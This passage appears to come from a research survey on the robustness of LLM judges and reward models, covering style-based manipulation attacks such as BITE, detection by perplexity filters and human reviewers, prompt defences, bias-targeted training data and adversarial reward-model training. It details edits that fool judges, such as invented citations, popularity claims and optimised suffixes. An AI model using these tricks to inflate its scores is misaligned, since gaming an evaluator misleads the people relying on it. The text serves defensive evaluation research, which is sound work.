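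Random prompts also make scores for unmanipulated answers less repeatable, because the judge may grade two identical answers with different prompts. Grading every answer with all three prompts and averaging the scores would solve this, but it would take three times as many judge calls. It would also give an attacker steadier feedback, as a panel of judges does.

### Judging errors that remain after a tidy rewrite

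Normalisation can only correct mistakes that come from style. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined judging errors on real schoolwork, where no one was trying to mislead the judge. Four recent judges (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) used a step-by-step marking scheme to grade 224 solutions by high-school students to 14 exam problems.

None of the four models matched the experts' mark exactly more than 38% of the time, while two human graders agreed exactly on 82% of a sample of 50 solutions. The models did better on LLM-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini's exact agreement, for example, was 37.7% on the students' work and 67.6% on the LLM-written solutions.

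Rewriting solutions in a standard format corrected few of Gemini's large marking errors, although untidy presentation had seemed a plausible cause. Mao and colleagues took 72 solutions that Gemini had misjudged by at least two points and rewrote them without changing the logic. The new mark was still at least two points off in 64 cases (88.9%). Eight cases improved, and only two received exactly the right mark.

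Even the eight improvements may be partly due to chance, because regrading solutions that Gemini had graded badly would probably have improved a few of the grades anyway.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the judge has trouble with the students' reasoning because it is less predictable to a language model than machine-written reasoning. Their measure of predictability averaged 0.110 for mistaken steps by students and 0.327 for mistaken steps by language models. Rewriting the students' steps in a standard format lowered the students' average to 0.060. A judge may therefore ignore style completely and still grade badly.

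### Detecting manipulated answers

If an operator cannot remove the effect of style without harming honest answers, they can try to find the manipulated answers and treat only those. Yang and colleagues ran an OpenAI prompt-injection detector on their attacks. It flagged 100% of the answers with injected instructions and 0% of those from BITE.

BITE claims too much when it takes the detector's failure as confirmation that BITE's answers are indistinguishable from ordinary text. The detector looks for instructions, and an answer with extra headings contains none. If any of the tested answers contained BITE's remark about earlier evaluators, the failure to flag those is more surprising, because a detector of this kind might have caught the remark.

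Yang and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation from the judge's explanations. GPT-4.1-mini rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how much it focused on style, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a detection. On AlpacaEval, this method flagged 79.5% of the attacked answers and 80.8% of the clean ones. On Arena-Hard-Auto, it flagged 2.8% of the attacked answers and 6.4% of the clean ones.

If one answer in ten on AlpacaEval came from an attacker, 9.9% of the flagged answers would be attacks, so flagging would be no better than picking answers at random. The large difference between the benchmarks suggests that the ratings depended mostly on how the judge writes its explanations in each setting. A judge that rewards markdown may also praise the answer's clarity and depth without mentioning the layout, in which case the second model can't detect the bias from the explanation.

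### Unusual wording and human readers

Alazraki and colleagues tested a filter that looks for text with high perplexity, meaning text that is hard to predict. It slides a ten-token window along the answer and flags the answer if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the filter would flag no more than 5% of ordinary answers.

They also showed a balanced sample of 400 answers to 16 people who had expertise in the field and knew which attacks to expect. Each person marked answers as attacked or not.

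| Attack | Share that the filter missed | Share that people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant sentences | 91% | 49% |
| Claimed popularity | 93% | 100% |
| Invented citation | 88% | 96% |
| Polished version added | 66% | 95% |
| Four-word phrase | 4% | 97% |
| Trained preambles | 90% | 14% |
| No attack | – | 12% |

A filter that flagged 5% of all answers at random would miss 95% of attacks, so missing 88% to 93% is only a little better. The filter works well against the four-word phrase because the phrase is odd English, but it misses most padding, fluent citations and remarks about other readers because they are easy to predict. Even the small success against padding may be due to length, because a longer answer contains more windows and so has more chances to cross the threshold.

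People were much better at spotting attacks that insert something recognisable. They almost always flagged two edits that BITE also uses, the citation and the claim of popularity. Yang and colleagues say that BITE's changes are not obvious to human evaluators, but they did not ask any evaluators. Their claim may hold for an answer with a few extra headings, but it is doubtful for one that quotes earlier evaluators' approval. An operator could look for these edits directly by checking whether a cited book exists and searching for sentences about the evaluation.

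Trained preambles are the hardest manipulation to detect. People flagged 14% of these answers and 12% of ordinary ones. If Alazraki and colleagues divided the sample evenly, each percentage is based on about 57 answers, so the difference is about one answer. The attack doesn't insert anything into a finished text, so readers have no added passage to find.

### Other signs of an attack

A defender might be able to detect an attack from the judge's output when the submitted text does not reveal it. Kaneko compared a model's reviews of papers before and after the attack. The larger the rise in score, the more the review's content changed, and its perplexity also rose slightly. The tone did not become noticeably more positive. Kaneko suggests that a defender could watch for unusual perplexity or for a mismatch between a review's tone and its score.

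These are trends across many papers, and Kaneko does not turn them into a detector with a known error rate. Each trend also comes from comparing the attacked paper with the original, which a conference would not have. The conference would see only one review and have to decide whether it was unusual compared with reviews of other papers, which already vary widely in tone and vocabulary.

A search also requires repeated queries, so the operator of a private judge could notice 25 similar versions of one answer and refuse to grade more than a few. But on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard-Auto, an attacker can search privately and submit only the winning answers, so the operator wouldn't see the search.

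An operator could also use rewriting to detect manipulation, by grading each answer twice, once as submitted and once in plain style, and looking closely at those whose scores drop a lot. Honest authors' text would not have to be replaced. In the normalisation experiment, BITE's answers fell by an average of 1.88 points on AlpacaEval and 2.99 on Arena-Hard-Auto in pointwise grading, while the original answers fell by 0.06 and 0.64. However, these averages do not show how many original answers also fell by two or three points, and an operator would need to know that before accusing anyone.

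## Can a judge be instructed or trained to ignore style?

Rewriting every answer removed most of BITE's advantage, but it also changed honest answers. An operator can instead change the judge by improving its prompt or training it further.

### Changing the prompt

The most obvious approach is to tell the judge in the prompt to disregard formatting. Soumik recommends this but did not test it. The strategies in that study instead change how the judge reaches its verdict. One has the judge analyze the answers step by step first, another adds a five-part marking scheme, and a third has the judge compare the answers in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts differ.

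Judges favored markdown less when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On Soumik's 50 layout pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. Gemini's drop is equivalent to eight of every 100 verdicts moving from markdown to prose. Human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 0.14, so reasoning closed about a quarter of the gap with humans for Gemini and about a third for Claude.

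The same prompt did not reduce the preference for longer answers. The table shows this preference on 50 pairs, and accuracy on 200 pairs from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has attractive but superficial features.

| Judge | Length bias, minimal prompt | Length bias, reasoning first | LLMBar, minimal prompt | LLMBar, reasoning first | LLMBar, both orders |
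|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% |

Length bias rose in four of the five judges, though most of the changes were small enough to be chance. An operator who adds a reasoning step to reduce markdown bias could end up with a judge that is easier to sway with padding.

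On LLMBar, reasoning before giving a verdict helped four judges and hurt none, though only Claude's gain of 13 points clearly exceeds chance. Comparing the answers in both orders lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. (Soumik's text gives the loss as 4 to 13 points, which does not match the paper's results table.) Accuracy fell because of the rule for ties. Every LLMBar pair has a right answer, so a tie always counts as an error, even if one of the two verdicts was correct.

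Reversing the order of the answers addresses position bias but not style bias, since an answer keeps its markdown in either position. BITE usually succeeded even though its judges saw both orders.

Soumik also combined all three strategies, which raised agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash. But Gemini Pro's markdown bias barely changed (0.74), and Claude's rose from 0.68 to 0.73. So a judge can agree with people more often and still be just as easy to influence with formatting.

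### Warnings and criteria

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested judges with RobustJudge, a framework of 15 attacks and eight defences. They compared nine common judge prompts and found that resistance to attack varied considerably, although all nine were clear and well structured. They then refined a prompt by changing one component at a time, such as the list of criteria or the request for an explanation, and keeping the version that worked best. The resulting prompt resisted several attacks better than the existing ones.

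In tests on machine translation, adding a defensive instruction to the prompt did not help. Attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence and 62% with the instruction. Having a second model check each answer reduced the rate to 27%, but that model also rejected a third of the honest answers. Most of these attacks insert text meant to mislead the judge, so the result may not apply to an instruction about style, but it is a reason for operators to test such an instruction before relying on it.

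Criteria written in advance may work better than a warning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges write their criteria for a question before applying them to every pair of answers. The judges' preferences then depended much less on which answers they were comparing. This experiment was not about style, but a judge that sets its criteria before it reads the answers cannot adjust them to suit an attractive one.

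### Pairs in which the worse answer looks better

Training can change the judge's preferences directly. People often choose the longer or better-formatted answer, so ordinary training data does not separate quality from style. Developers can separate them by building pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The better answer just says that 0.9 is larger, while the worse one says that 0.11 is larger and cites volume 4 of a book called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*.

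Training on such a pair usually minimises the loss used for reward models, −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) ). Suppose the citation leads a judge to score the wrong answer 3 and the right one 2. The loss is −log σ(−1), or 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to 0.31. Giving more credit for citations would increase the loss, so the judge has to learn to distinguish the answers by something else.

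The judge could learn to check the numbers, but it could also learn to distrust citations. Suppose its score is the sum of a content part with weight w_c and a style part with weight w_s. If the better answer is one unit ahead on content and one unit behind on style, its score is higher by w_c − w_s. With w_c fixed at 1, lowering w_s from 1 to 0 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, and lowering it to −1 reduces the loss to 0.13. Because the loss keeps falling after w_s passes zero, a judge that sees only such pairs may learn to penalise style rather than ignore it. Developers can guard against this by also including pairs in which the better answer has the citation.

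Park and colleagues published OffsetBias, an early dataset of this kind, in 2024. Its worse answers contain serious errors but look good on the surface. Zhou and colleagues criticise it for relying on general errors rather than particular biases, and designed their own training data to cover twelve biases.

### Twelve biases

Seven of the twelve concern an answer's surface: length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two concern the context, such as a statement that most people prefer one of the answers. The others are the order of the answers and the writer's stated gender or race. At least five of BITE's eight edits closely match items on this list.

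Zhou and colleagues distinguish a bias from an ordinary error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may simply have missed the mistake. Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, therefore counts only the pairs that the judge got right before they added a misleading feature:

bias sensitivity rate = (pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after) / (pairs judged correctly before)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and adding the feature makes it wrong on eight of those 80, the rate is 10%.

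For the tests of surface features, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote pairs of answers that people had already compared, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. The full test has 4,504 pairs.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges, all released in 2025 or earlier. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. Among the better judges, attractive formatting misled Claude in 22.1% of the pairs it had judged correctly, and length misled o4-mini in 30.5%.

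These rates overstate the loss of accuracy because some verdicts also change from wrong to right. Claude went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, so its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. Some of Claude's changes may be random variation rather than bias.

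### How the training works

To make the training data for surface features, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers to each question, each containing a subtle error and strongly displaying one of the features. GPT-4o then checked whether the original better answer was still better, and the 11.9% of examples that failed this check were removed. In one removed example, a user had written "I want to argue with you", and the supposedly worse answer was a well-organised guide to debating that was more useful than the original reply.

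Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining examples. The intended feature was present in 87%, and the better answer was still better in 96%.

The training method depends on the kind of judge. For a judge that writes out its reasoning and verdict, training has two stages:

1. In supervised training, the judge learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o, with 100 examples for each bias.
2. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair. A correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, with half a point off for a badly formatted reply. Training makes the judgments with above-average rewards more likely.

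Most of the improvement comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning. Used alone, it lowered the bias sensitivity rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 12.7%, while supervised training alone lowered it only to 26.4%. The two stages together lowered it to 10.8%, or to 20.7% when the training data left out the specially built pairs.

For a judge that outputs only a score, Zhou and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which compares the better answer with all the worse ones at once:

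−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ_i exp(s_i/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the better answer, s⁻ is the score of the original worse answer, and the s_i are the scores of the wrong answers with added features. The constant τ, which they set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between scores. Suppose the better answer scores 2, the original worse one scores 1, and a wrong answer with an impressive citation also scores 2. The loss is then 0.76, and it falls to 0.14 if the score of the answer with the citation drops to 0.

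The table compares three kinds of training data. The last column averages agreement with the correct preference on four general benchmarks for judges.

| Judge | Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with added features | Bias sensitivity rate | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 64.3% |
| | OffsetBias added | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% | 63.6% |
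| | Twelve biases added | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | Ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 72.9% |
| | OffsetBias added | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% | 73.5% |
| | Twelve biases added | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores | Ordinary pairs | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 72.4% |
| | OffsetBias added | 78.4% | 63.5% | 27.7% | 71.5% |
| | Twelve biases added | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 72.4% |

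Training on the twelve biases cut the rate by about half for written verdicts and by about two-thirds for scores. The comparison with OffsetBias is not quite fair for written verdicts, because that judge received only supervised training, which did little in Zhou and colleagues' test. The test also covers the same twelve biases as their training data, but a different model did the rewriting, so the judges could not succeed just by recognising GPT-4o's writing.

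General accuracy hardly changed for the judges that output scores and fell by about two points for the one that writes verdicts. But on JudgeBench, which focuses on objective correctness, all three judges did worse than after ordinary training, by 2.6 to 4.0 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but they are concerning because the training was supposed to make the judges rely more on content.

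### Did the judges learn to dislike style?

After training on the twelve biases, all three judges were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate when the misleading features were present than when they were absent. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well in both cases. The difference suggests that the judges may have learned to count the features against an answer.

The bias sensitivity rate cannot show this because it counts only changes from right to wrong. The published figures imply that Qwen's written verdicts changed from right to wrong on about 8% of all pairs and from wrong to right on about 13%. In the tests of surface features, the worse answer always has the added feature, so a judge that penalises the feature gains accuracy.

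Another possible explanation is that the rewritten pairs may be easier to judge than the originals, because they include only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice matched the human choice. Adding the same features to the better answers would distinguish between the two explanations, because a judge that penalises style would then become less accurate.

Zhou and colleagues got their best result for written verdicts with one special pair for every four ordinary pairs. When they used equal numbers, the bias sensitivity rate was slightly higher, at 11.9%, and the average on the general benchmarks fell to 58.2%, six points below ordinary training. They suggest that too many biased examples dilute what the judge learns about quality.

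Overcorrection would hurt honest writers whose answers need length or structure, such as a long proof or a set of installation steps. Attackers could also exploit it by cutting explanations or removing headings to raise a score. BITE's list has no such edits, so an overcorrected judge could look safe when tested with BITE.

Soumik's experiment shows how to check whether judges overcorrect for length. When prompted to reason first, the judges still preferred a complete answer to a shortened copy in 92% to 100% of 25 pairs. The prompt did not make them penalise useful length, at least when the difference was large.

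### Training on answers that fool the judge

Zhou and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to cover. In adversarial training, developers use an attacking model to find answers that fool the current judge, retrain the judge on those answers, and then repeat the attack on the new judge.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied this method to reward models. The attacker is a language model that they train with reinforcement learning to write answers which the target model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, the attacker's reward is:

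R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt

An answer that fails this condition gets a much lower reward. The weight λ is between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model outweighs a high score from the target.

Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker generates answers, and a filter keeps those on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
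2. Each of these becomes the worse answer in a new training pair, with an ordinary answer of above-average score as the better one.
3. The developers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The attack worked well on three leading reward models of the time. Human annotators confirmed that the reward model had preferred a worse answer in 79% to 100% of the examples they checked, about 50 per model. Each model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, one accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and one rewarded answers without punctuation.

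These faults are not stylistic biases in the usual sense, and the method is poorly suited to finding those. If λ is 10 and padding raises both models' scores by half a point, the attacker gains 0.5 from the target but loses 5 from the second model, so it learns to avoid padding. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an answer that all the reward models overrate. This limitation matters for length because all ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested gave detailed answers the highest average score.

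The same problem affects one of their comparisons. Rewriting answers in five styles, including biblical and satirical prose, never produced a successful attack. But an attack qualified as successful only if another reward model scored the rewritten answer lower than the original, so a style that both models overrate would not have counted.

### A new search after training

Bukharin and colleagues reran their attacker after each round of retraining, and after two rounds it no longer found answers that fooled the model. This is a stronger test than a fixed set of biased answers, but they used the same search method each time, and another method might still have succeeded.

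They also used the retrained reward models to train a chatbot, which is another kind of search for high scores. Its answers kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a simulated version of the experiment, the answers also grew only slightly longer. But other language models and reward models assessed the answers, and they could have wrongly scored some changes in style as improvements in quality.

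The extra protection tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained chatbot worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacker's answers.

In their RobustJudge tests, Li and colleagues attacked PAI-Judge, a fine-tuned judge that Alibaba Cloud offers as a service. Standard attacks had little effect, but answers that they had optimised and combined with long suffixes got past its defences and raised the scores it gave. The suffixes are much cruder than a stylistic edit, but the result shows why a new search for attacks matters, because testing only a fixed list of known attacks would have made this judge look safe.

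Zhou and colleagues' training comes closest to covering BITE's edits, but they evaluated their judges only on a fixed test. An attacker using BITE could switch from invented citations to edits that the training did not clearly cover, such as converting the answer to JSON.
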